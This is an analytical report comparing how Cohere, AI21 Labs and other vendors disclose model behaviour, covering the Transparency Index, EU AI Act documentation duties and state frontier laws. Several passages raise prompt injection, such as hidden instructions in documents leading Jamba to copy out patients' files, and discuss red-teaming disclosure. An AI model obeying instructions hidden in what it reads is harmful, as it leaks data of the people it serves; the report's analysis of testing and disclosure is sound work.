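OpenAI publishes a new card with each major release, and its cards are far more useful than Cohere's or AI21's documents for learning how a current model behaves. AI21's most detailed results are for a model it has withdrawn, and Cohere's framework describes the company's general methods. It would be unreasonable to expect a company as small as AI21 to produce hundreds of pages for every version, but it could have published a page of scores for Jamba2 on the tests it had already built for Jamba 1.5.

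Cohere and AI21 do better on two points. Cohere states a release rule in a single sentence that a customer can remember and challenge. AI21 and Enkrypt released the retrained weights and the data set, whereas researchers who doubt OpenAI's figures can only test GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's own service.

### Jamba after the end of model sales

Much of AI21's documentation stayed online after May 2026. The usage guidelines were still available in August, and the Hugging Face page where anyone can download Jamba Mini 1.6 was still up in late July. NVIDIA also still had a page for Jamba 1.5 Mini in July, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owned nor developed the model.

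There is less sign that anyone was maintaining the documents. In early September, the latest entry in AI21's public changelog was from 1 December 2025 and announced a button for copying documentation pages. AI21 had added no entry for the release of Jamba2 in January or the end of model sales in May.

Globes reported in May that AI21's remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of its language models. This is hard to reconcile with CTech's report that the company had halted Jamba's development. Since AI21 now focuses on training other developers' models, customers can't count on another version of Jamba.

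What happens next to a customer depends on where its copy of the model runs. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gave 26 November 2026 as the last day for Jamba 1.5 Large and Mini. After that, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with AI21. AWS gave six months' notice, warned that prices might rise in the last three months, and left customers to change their own software. AI21 had dropped both models from its own service more than eighteen months earlier, so some Bedrock customers had been using a model its developer no longer offered directly.

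AWS's model card *Jamba 1.5 Mini* gives Bedrock customers little information about safety. It covers launch and withdrawal dates, size limits, prices and sample code, but no safety tests. Amazon directs readers to a separate card for more on the model's development and performance. Cohere's customers on Bedrock faced the same deadlines when AWS withdrew the older Command R and Command R+ models in August 2026, though they could at least move to a newer Cohere model.

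Companies that run Jamba on their own servers have no deadline, because nobody can switch the model off remotely. They should keep their own copies of the weights and documentation, since AI21 could take either offline. They should also check the licence for the version they use. Jamba2 Mini has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but NVIDIA says the Jamba 1.5 Mini licence is for research and non-commercial use, with separate conditions for commercial use.

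Their larger problem is getting faults fixed. If the insurer finds that a new kind of hidden instruction makes Jamba copy out patients' files, it can write to the safety address in AI21's documentation, but AI21 has not publicly committed to fixing the fault. The insurer could filter incoming documents, switch to another model or train Jamba further. Enkrypt's work is encouraging about further training, because Boettcher designed it to test whether an outside company could retrain Jamba from the public weights. After retraining, the insurer would have to check for itself whether the model had started to refuse ordinary claims.

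## Do enterprise vendors tell the public less? Evidence from the Transparency Index

In the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that sell mainly to businesses told the public far more than the others did. The index has compared many developers on the same questions since 2023. It uses "foundation model" to mean a large model that people adapt to many uses, such as GPT-4 or Jamba. Cohere and AI21 Labs publish far less about how their models behave than OpenAI does, but two companies are too few to show whether enterprise vendors in general are more secretive.

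### How the researchers made the index

That edition is the third. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a notice from the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced it on 9 December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, still treated it as current on 13 October 2026.

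*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use after release. A company gets one point or none for each indicator.

In April 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their main model and had four to six weeks to do it. The researchers then chose six more companies for their importance and wrote those companies' reports themselves from public material. They also had an AI agent search the six companies' websites. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. All of this material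 was public, so an insurer's project team reading a vendor's website would probably overlook a good deal too.

Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to reply, which often led to further emails and meetings. The average score rose by nearly ten points during this phase, and AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

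Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, hosts the finished reports online, where the bank can read them without signing anything. Each report gives the questions, the company's answers, the scores and the reasons for them. Some of the answers would help the bank find out whether a vendor will train models on its customers' letters. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* records that Writer does not train on customer data. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21 Labs lists data from its existing products, used "with user permission", among its sources.

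### The scores

Wan and colleagues classify a company as selling to businesses if it has its own API for its main model but no phone app, and as selling to consumers if it has an app but no API. A company with both is a hybrid.

| Company | Score | Type | Wrote its own report | Published the scored model's weights | Points for risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Business | Yes | Yes | 9 |
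| Writer | 72 | Business | Yes | No | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Business | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Hybrid | No | No | 7 |
| Google | 41 | Hybrid | Yes | No | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | Business | Yes | No | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Hybrid | Yes | No | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Hybrid | No | Yes | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | Consumer | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Hybrid | No | Yes | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | Hybrid | No | No | 1 |
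| Midjourney | 14 | Consumer | No | No | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | Hybrid | No | No | 0 |

The four business vendors scored 95, 72, 66 and 39, an average of 68. The other nine scored 257 points in total, an average of about 29. The gap is widest on training data and computing power, where the business vendors earned around five times as many points as the rest.

The researchers suggest that business buyers want more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. That would explain why vendors inform their customers, but vendors could do this privately under an NDA. A vendor that publishes the same facts must also expect some benefit from publicity. AI21 Labs cited its index score when the OECD asked how it showed accountability, and IBM advertises its Granite models as "enterprise-grade" and trustworthy.

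### Testing the gap

Three of the four enterprise companies largely account for the average of 68. Amazon, the fourth, scored below Anthropic and Google, and acknowledges in its report that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators. The result also depends on how companies are classified. Anthropic counts as a hybrid because it has a phone app, regardless of how much of its revenue comes from businesses.

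Four companies picked at random from the 13 would include the three highest scorers in only 10 of 715 possible combinations, or 1.4%. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, but something other than the type of customer could have produced it.

An obvious possible explanation for the difference in scores is who wrote the report. All four business vendors wrote their own, but only three of the other nine companies did. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. A company can disclose things that outsiders could not find, such as how it organises its staff. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

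A fairer comparison therefore leaves out the companies that wrote nothing. Google, Meta and OpenAI average about 36, so the business vendors' lead shrinks from 39 points to 32. That is still large, but it is now based on seven companies. Four picked at random from those seven would include the top three in 4 of 35 combinations, or 11%, so the evidence that customers make the difference is much weaker.

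Companies that agree to write reports may already be more open. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on things anyone can see, such as a change log or published weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Some of the difference in scores therefore reflects a real difference in openness, and some comes from the effort of filling in the form. IBM made that effort, and nearly all its answers follow the layout of the samples the researchers sent out. The researchers disclose that Stanford's centres have partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scoring. They publish every answer and the reason for its score, so readers can check IBM's 95 points one by one.

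Open weights explain less of the difference in scores than the averages suggest. The five developers that published the weights of the scored model average 50, and the eight that did not average 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average about 30, close to the 28 of the six closed developers outside the business group. Writer came second without publishing its weights. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, but they will find little more about what the company tested before release than they would for a closed model.

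### The companies that stayed out

Ten of the 23 companies are missing from the results. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe, Baidu and 01.AI declined. Wan and colleagues do not name the tenth company. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

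Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. Wan and colleagues don't match the reasons to the companies, so it is unclear whether the third came from Cohere. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also focus on enterprise customers, and they answered most of the questions.

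Refusing to send a report did not always keep a company out of the index, since the researchers scored six companies that had sent none. Cohere is therefore absent partly because the researchers chose to spend that effort on Anthropic, DeepSeek and others they considered more significant.

The missing companies could change the comparison, because the business vendors in the index are all volunteers. The business average would fall from 68 to about 50, still well above 29, if Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia all counted as business vendors and had each scored 25, the average for companies the researchers covered themselves. If all ten missing companies were business vendors and had each scored 14, the lowest score in this edition, the average would be 29.4 and the gap would be gone. That case is unrealistic, since Apple, for example, sells mostly to consumers, but it means that the index can't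 show that enterprise vendors as a whole are more open than other developers. It does show that some of them are, and that a company can sell to businesses and still be open.

### What the scores show about safety tests

The insurer can learn little about safety testing from a total score. Only ten of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks and the safeguards its developer trained into it, and one of those is about security against theft of the weights. A company could publish nothing on any of the ten and still score 90. Exame notes that the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A vendor would get the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one.

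On these ten indicators alone, the order changes. IBM is still first with nine points, but OpenAI, seventh overall, ties with Anthropic for second, ahead of AI21 Labs, Amazon and Writer. Writer, second overall, has four points. Its best scores were in other areas, with full marks on computing power and on how customers use its models. It disclosed, for example, that its model cost around $7 million to $8 million to build. Such disclosures are rare and useful to an economist, but they don't help an insurer that wants to know how often the model leaves out a test result.

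| What the company disclosed | IBM | Writer | AI21 Labs | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests, published with the model | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside parties it hired to assess risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results showing whether the safeguards work | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
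| Extra safeguards for enterprise customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 13 companies, only the four with a "yes" in the first row tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, while 12 published tests of what their models can do. Disclosure of risk testing may not have improved much since. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

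Writer earned its two points for risks by listing the risks it considered and disclosing information about pre-release outside evaluation. Both disclosures are useful, but neither gives a customer a failure rate.

Even a point for risk tests may rest on narrow evidence. IBM's report gives scores on a benchmark called ATTAQ for seven kinds of harm. Higher is better, and the scores range from 0.81 for leaking personal data, which an insurer would want to ask about, to 0.87 for deception. None of the seven covers leaving a fact out of a summary. The scores that Wan and colleagues reproduce are also for Granite 3.0 8B Instruct, whereas the model in the index is Granite 3.3. IBM was the only company to publish the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests, so a customer could at least run them on the newer version.

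The same caution applies to AI21 Labs. The index covers Jamba 1.6, but the detailed safety scores that AI21 published in 2024 and 2025 were for Jamba 1.5. A buyer should check the company's report to see which tests earned the point. AI21 got no point for showing that its safeguards work, although its paper on Jamba 1.5a had compared scores before and after safety training. AI21 is unlikely to have overlooked that paper, because Shanen Boettcher, who wrote it, was also one of the company's two contacts for the index. The most likely reason for the missing point is that the results were for a different model.

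The indicator on enterprise safeguards is the least useful for choosing between vendors, though it sounds the most relevant to the insurer, because all six companies in the table have the point, as do Google and Alibaba. A developer earns it by disclosing additional or specialised safeguards for enterprise users, without having to show that they work. Of the four business vendors, only IBM published results on whether any of its safeguards work. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat such tests.

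Scores for what happens after release also need careful reading. A company can earn a point by stating that it does not have a piece of information, if it names the party that does. Wan and colleagues introduced this rule because a developer may depend on its cloud provider for figures such as energy use. IBM and Writer both disclosed that their customers do not tell them how much they use the models or for what. Writer's 100% on usage and IBM's 80% may therefore include points for these disclosures. The disclosures are honest, but a reader who sees "100%" could easily conclude that Writer has published detailed usage figures.

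### AI21 Labs and Cohere since 2023

In the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using only public information. The average score was 37. Cohere was close to that, in a middle group with Google and Anthropic, and AI21 Labs was well below it with 25. Two years later, AI21 Labs ranked third with 66 and Cohere had no score.

In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the average score rose to 58. Much of AI21's rise came from responding to these requests, with roughly half of its points that year awarded for information it had never published before. The same was true of Writer and Aleph Alpha, Cohere's merger partner. In 2025 AI21's score fell by fewer than ten points, while the average fell by 17.

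Scores from different years are hard to compare because the 2025 index kept only nine indicators unchanged and introduced 55 new ones, many of them stricter. The companies in the index also changed. Still, of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, only IBM (64 to 95) and Writer (56 to 72) improved, and both are business vendors. OpenAI dropped 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing some things. Its 2024 report on Jurassic-2, an earlier family of models, gave the computing work for training (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy used (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours), and an estimate of the carbon emissions. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) records that the company also used the index to reveal for the first time the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

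For Jamba 1.6, AI21 gave none of these figures. On the environment, it wrote that its cloud providers had their own sustainability and carbon-offset programmes. Its answer on hardware also became vaguer, though it did not lose a point for this. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, and in 2025 it mentioned "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40 between the two makers.

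The missing figures matter little to an insurer worried about bad summaries, but a customer that reports its own carbon footprint might want them. A vendor can voluntarily disclose something for one model and leave it out for the next without breaking any promise, as AI21 did here. AI21 did not withdraw the old numbers, and Stanford still hosts the 2024 report. This helps companies that still run AI21's models, because AI21 can't take Stanford's copy offline. However, that report covers nothing after Jamba 1.6, and the researchers have published no report on Jamba2.

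The closest thing to a recent outside score for Cohere comes from a separate assessment that Papadatos (2025) of SaferAI took part in, which rated 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and concern catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Cohere openly declines in its framework to base release decisions on such risks, so a low score was almost inevitable.

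The 8% is a fair measure of Cohere's commitments on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't measure how much Cohere tells the public about training data, usage or everyday errors, which make up most of what the Transparency Index covers. To compare Cohere with IBM or Writer on disclosure, a buyer could pick the index's published questions that matter to its own use and send them to Cohere.

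## What regulators can see

Cohere could decline to take part in the Transparency Index, but it can't opt out of the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them, and officials can demand information that vendors show to nobody else. However, most of this information stays with the vendor until an official asks for it, and the official must then keep it confidential.

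### Four duties for model developers

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, so other companies can build products on it. To identify one, the European Commission mainly looks at whether the model can generate language, images or video and whether its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The main models of Cohere and AI21 Labs almost certainly qualify as general-purpose.

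The duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of that part of the law, lists four:

1. The developer must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. It must provide this when the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, or a national authority asks.
2. It must give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on its model. They need enough to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
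3. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have reserved their rights.
4. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the first two documents. Only the last of the four duties requires the developer to publish anything.

The second duty helps only some customers, even among those running the same model. If an insurer's engineers build their own claims tool on a Cohere model and put it into use under the insurer's name, the insurer is probably a downstream provider with a right to request Cohere's documentation on the model. If its staff use North instead, Cohere has built the whole system, and the insurer is only a user without that right.

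### Who receives each item

Independent experts drew up the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a Model Documentation Form that puts the information for officials and downstream providers in one place. Boxes beside each field show who should receive it. The table below lists the main fields and adds a column for what the developer must publish in its training summary.

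| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and EU release date | On request | On request | Yes | Yes |
| Usage policy and intended uses | On request | On request | Yes | No duty |
| Number of parameters | On request, to two significant figures | On request, as a range | As a range | No duty |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes | No duty |
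| Types and origin of training data | On request | On request | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against illegal content in the data | On request | On request | No | In outline |
| Measures against bias in the data | On request | On request | No | No duty |
| Main steps and design choices in training | On request | On request | No | No duty |
| Computing operations used in training | On request, to two significant figures | On request, as an order of magnitude | No | No duty |
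| Energy used in training | On request | On request | No | No duty |
| Results of evaluations | On request, but the form has no field for them | On request, but the form has no field for them | Only what they need to understand the model | No duty |

Developers must give downstream providers their part of the form without waiting for a request. Most of that part helps engineers connect the model to other software. An employer that builds a CV-screening tool will learn which kinds of data went into the model and how the developer cleaned them, but the information on the developer's measures against biased data is only for officials. The employer could still ask about those measures.

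Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and they can ask only for items strictly necessary for their work at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. If a French regulator wanted to check that CV-screening tool, it would have to ask the AI Office to obtain the model's documentation from Cohere.

Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. This could matter more to a regulator than to a customer. If a claimant's case about a 2026 summary reached a court or an authority in 2033, Cohere should still have its documentation for the version the insurer used, even if it had taken down the public page.

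### The missing field for test results

Article 53 requires developers to document the results of their evaluations, but the form has no field for these results. A company could complete every field without recording how often its model obeys instructions hidden in a letter. The longest recommended answers, at 400 words, describe the training process and the measures for detecting unsuitable data.

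Oliver and Bommasani acknowledge that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the AI Office can ask for additional information it needs. An official who wants failure rates can therefore request them but, like the bank with its security questionnaire, has to know to ask.

Downstream providers have a similar right. If they need more information to understand a model's abilities and limitations for their own system, a company that has signed the Code must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The insurer could ask how often a model follows hidden instructions, because it can't design a safe claims tool without knowing. It would have a weaker case for the full red-teaming report, since the vendor may protect trade secrets. The Act sets no 14-day limit, so a customer of a company that hasn't signed the Code may wait longer.

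Officials must keep what they receive confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other business information. Oliver and Bommasani apply the same duty to anyone who receives information from the form, so a downstream provider may not be free to publish its copy. They encourage companies to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but do not require it.

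The AI Act therefore creates a second private channel for documentation, alongside the vendor's own. The insurer gains a right to some information it previously had to negotiate for, while the researcher gains only the training summary. A claimant cannot see the technical documentation, even if an official has used it to investigate the system that summarised her file.

### What Cohere has published under the Act

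Two weeks after the Code was published and nine days before the duties began, Cohere announced in *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) that it intended to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Cohere as a signatory in September 2026. Cohere's trust portal also offers an FAQ document about the Code.

Cohere's (2026) documentation page for Command A+ is more useful to a buyer. It includes much of the information that the form assigns to downstream providers, under similar headings. It covers the model's architecture, inputs and outputs, licence, hardware, software, training data and data processing. Anyone can read it without an account or an NDA. It also states the model's exact size, 218 billion parameters, although the form would let Cohere give customers only a range of 100 to 500 billion.

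Cohere's page does not give the computing operations or energy used in training, which the form reserves for officials. It also has no safety test results. Cohere has publicly met the form's main requirements, but the insurer still can't find out from the page how often Command A+ leaves out a test result.

Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) is a separate seven-page document. It is marked as the first version and dated 31 July, ten weeks after the model's release in the EU and two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules. It names a German subsidiary, Cohere Germany GmbH, as the provider, so EU officials can deal with a company in their own jurisdiction.

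The summary gives little detail about sources. The only large public dataset that Cohere names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It describes its private datasets as coming from "various third parties" in fields such as education, government and science. In the template's field for the most relevant domain names that crawlers visited, Cohere describes kinds of content and names no websites. A newspaper publisher could not tell from this answer whether its articles were in the training data.

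The template limits the detail on size to three bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The largest size in the middle band is 10,000 times the smallest. AI21 voluntarily gave a far more precise figure, 1.2 trillion tokens, for its older Jurassic-2 models.

Some answers help a customer. Cohere confirms that it may train on prompts from its hosted service where a customer's settings and terms allow it, and says it removes identifying details. It also says it generated synthetic training data with its own models, including Command A, and stopped using its own web crawler before August 2025. These answers are public and bear Cohere's name, which makes them better evidence than a salesperson's reply to a questionnaire.

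A customer could also ask Cohere why the two documents give different dates. The documentation page lists the model's knowledge cut-off as 1 April 2025, but according to the training summary, Cohere collected data up to April 2026. Both can be true if the newer data taught the model how to do tasks and contained few facts about recent events. A bank whose letters refer to a change in the law in late 2025 would be safer assuming that the model doesn't know about it.

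### AI21 Labs and the Code

AI21 Labs is not on the European Commission's list of companies that have signed the whole Code, and it was also missing from an April 2026 version. The list had 28 companies in April and 21 by September, because eight names had disappeared and one had been added. The Commission does not explain the changes on the page. None of the companies that disappeared, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, was a well-known model developer.

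The other three business vendors in the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and Amazon, have signed. So have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed. Signatories score at both ends of the index, from IBM with 95 points to Mistral with 18, so a signature is a poor indicator of how much a company tells the public.

AI21 was not legally required to sign, but a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. AI21's answers to the OECD wouldn't be enough on their own, because they leave out most of the details in the form.

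### The exemption for open-source models

The first two duties in Article 53 don't apply to a model with a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public training summary.

*Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. The word "free" can also exclude a developer that makes money from the model in other ways, such as by charging for technical support, training or maintenance.

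| Model | Licence | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | Apache 2.0 | Yes, but Cohere's paid services may count against the exemption |
| Command A Reasoning | Non-commercial | No |
| Jamba2 Mini | Apache 2.0 | Yes, with a similar doubt about paid services |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | Research and non-commercial use, with separate conditions for commercial use | Probably not |

The European Open Source AI Index's *Command A* records the licence for Command A Reasoning, the predecessor of Command A+. Because the older model's weights come with more restrictions, Cohere owes full documentation on it and may owe less on the newer one.

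Cohere's case for exempting Command A+ is fairly strong, since anyone can download the model, change it and sell products based on it without paying Cohere. But Cohere also sells the model on dedicated servers and helps companies install it. If the Commission treated those sales as making money from the model itself, the exemption would not apply. A reasonable test would be whether users have to buy these services to get the model, and they don't.

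Oliver and Bommasani state that the documentation measures, including the 14-day right to further information, do not apply to an exempt model. The insurer could no longer insist on learning what Cohere's testers had found, though it could download Command A+ and test it on its own files, which is more than it could do with a closed model. This may be acceptable for a company with good engineers, but a small insurer would lose its right to information and be unable to test the model properly itself.

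Cohere has published its documentation for Command A+ anyway, so the exemption has made little difference so far. It might matter if a customer asked Cohere about a weakness that the published documentation doesn't cover.

### Who documents a retrained model

AI21 Labs now further trains other developers' open models for customers. Under the Act, a company that changes a model enough becomes the provider of the changed version. Oliver and Bommasani limit that company's documentation to its changes. This would suit AI21's customers, who need to know what the further training did.

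Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains a model becomes a provider, as a rough test, only if that training uses more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original model. For a model the size of Jurassic-2, which took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, the threshold would be 2 × 10²³. Training a model on one company's documents and procedures normally takes a tiny fraction of that.

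AI21 would therefore rarely owe its customers any documentation under Article 53. The original developer only has to provide information on the original model, and may be exempt if that model is open source. A bank that buys such a model should use the contract to fill this gap, by requiring test results on the same letters before and after AI21's training, including how often each version follows hidden instructions.

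### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes these as the most advanced models at the time, or models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Developers of such models have to do several more things:

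- notify the Commission
- test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests
- assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Officials can expect safety evidence from these providers, which they can't expect from the basic form. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the duty to conduct and document adversarial testing. That documentation is close to what an insurer would like to read.

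AI21's last published training figure was 6 × 10²³ operations for Jurassic-2, about one-seventeenth of the 10²⁵ that would trigger the stricter rules. AI21 has since stopped publishing this figure, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for Jamba.

Cohere has not published the training compute for Command A+, but a rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Command A+ uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 150 billion operations. To reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Cohere would have had to train the model on about 67 trillion tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of the threshold.

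This estimate leaves out the later stages of training and the generation of synthetic data, which can be substantial. Command A+ is still probably below the threshold, and its middling benchmark results support this. The AI Office doesn't need such estimates, because it can ask Cohere for the figure to two significant digits. A national authority would receive only the order of magnitude, so it couldn't tell a model well below the threshold from one approaching it.

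The number of training operations is a crude measure of danger, because a small model good at finding software faults could do more harm than a larger one that mainly translates documents. The threshold is easy to check, though, and the Commission can still place a model below it in the stricter group. For now, Cohere and AI21 probably have no legal duty to run the tests for catastrophic risks that Cohere declined to adopt in its framework.

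### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

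A model's release date determines which deadline applies. AI21 released Jamba2 in January 2026 and Cohere released Command A+ in May 2026, so the duties applied to both models from the day of release, and the Commission can already enforce them. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Jamba 1.5 and 1.6, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then, more than a year will have passed since AI21 stopped selling its own models, and many of the people who could write the documentation may have left.

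Customers may never hear that the AI Office has requested information from a company. The transparency chapter of the Code requires the AI Office to tell the company why it wants the information, but does not require either to tell anyone else. If the AI Office asked Cohere for its evaluation results and found them poor, customers would probably learn of it only if the Commission took public action or Cohere changed the model.

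The AI Office can also see little of how customers use a model. Cohere has no prompts or outputs from private deployments, so an official investigating wrongly refused claims would have to get the logs and the evaluation report from the insurer. The form describes the model as Cohere released it, but the insurer may have added its own filters, instructions and further training.

On 31 July 2026, Cohere (2026) announced that it had also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers how companies mark text, images and other material made with AI. It signed the section for companies that provide AI systems. The recipient of a marked letter from a bank can tell that software wrote it, but not whether the fee in it is right. In the same announcement, Cohere said that it works with the AI Office through the group of companies that have signed the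 earlier Code. This may give Cohere some influence over how officials interpret the rules, and it gives officials an informal view of the company that customers don't have.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

The best-known American state laws on advanced models apply above a higher threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. These developers must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

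Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Incident reports and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state is due to publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the incidents, so a customer may not be able to tell which vendor had an incident.

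New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds for computing operations and revenue.

Neither law is likely to cover Cohere or AI21 Labs. AI21's figure for Jurassic-2 is less than one-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations. By the earlier rule of thumb, Cohere would have needed about 670 trillion tokens to train Command A+ to that level. Revenue doesn't matter unless a developer has trained a model that large, so Cohere could pass $500 million a year and still not have to report to either state. A California health insurer that buys from Cohere gets no extra safety information through these laws, while one that buys from OpenAI can read the reports OpenAI has to publish.

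## Arguments for and against keeping safety documents private

No law in the EU or the United States requires Cohere to publish its test results, so the company decides what to put online, what to share under an NDA and what to keep private. Vendors have good reasons for some of this secrecy, but those reasons apply better to security documents than to information about how a model behaves.

### The case for the private channel

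A full SOC 2 or penetration-test report would save an attacker work, because it describes the vendor's systems and the controls that failed. A red-teaming report would do the same if it printed the exact wording of a hidden instruction that works. The case for keeping such wording private is stronger than it is for ordinary software flaws. A software company can usually patch a flaw quickly, but an AI vendor may have to retrain the model, and customers with private deployments may run the old version for months afterwards.

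Security specialists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether secrecy makes systems safer. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) start from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They concede that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes.

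Vendors could treat attack prompts the same way and still publish the success rate immediately. An attacker gains little from knowing that 9% of hidden instructions worked on a certain version, and nothing from a score for bias or for omitted test results. A better reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers could train their models on them, but this doesn't apply to the scores either.

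The second argument for keeping safety documents private is that customers can ask about their own use. A bank that uses a model to draft letters about fees has questions that no general document covers, and a call with an engineer may answer them in ten minutes. Such calls are useful, but they are a poor reason to withhold results that every customer would want, and they only help buyers who know what to ask.

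Vendors can also be franker under an NDA. For example, an engineer who doesn't expect her words to be published can admit that the model handles scanned tables badly. There is some evidence for this from the largest developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about their models, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. The answers included information not in the companies' public documents.

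However, METR was not a customer, and a vendor trying to win a contract has a reason to sound reassuring even in private. METR could also publish its report without the four companies' approval, whereas a customer usually has to keep what it learns to itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) agrees with vendors that many safety details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. Few purchasing departments have that expertise. The paper concludes that independent auditors should see those details.

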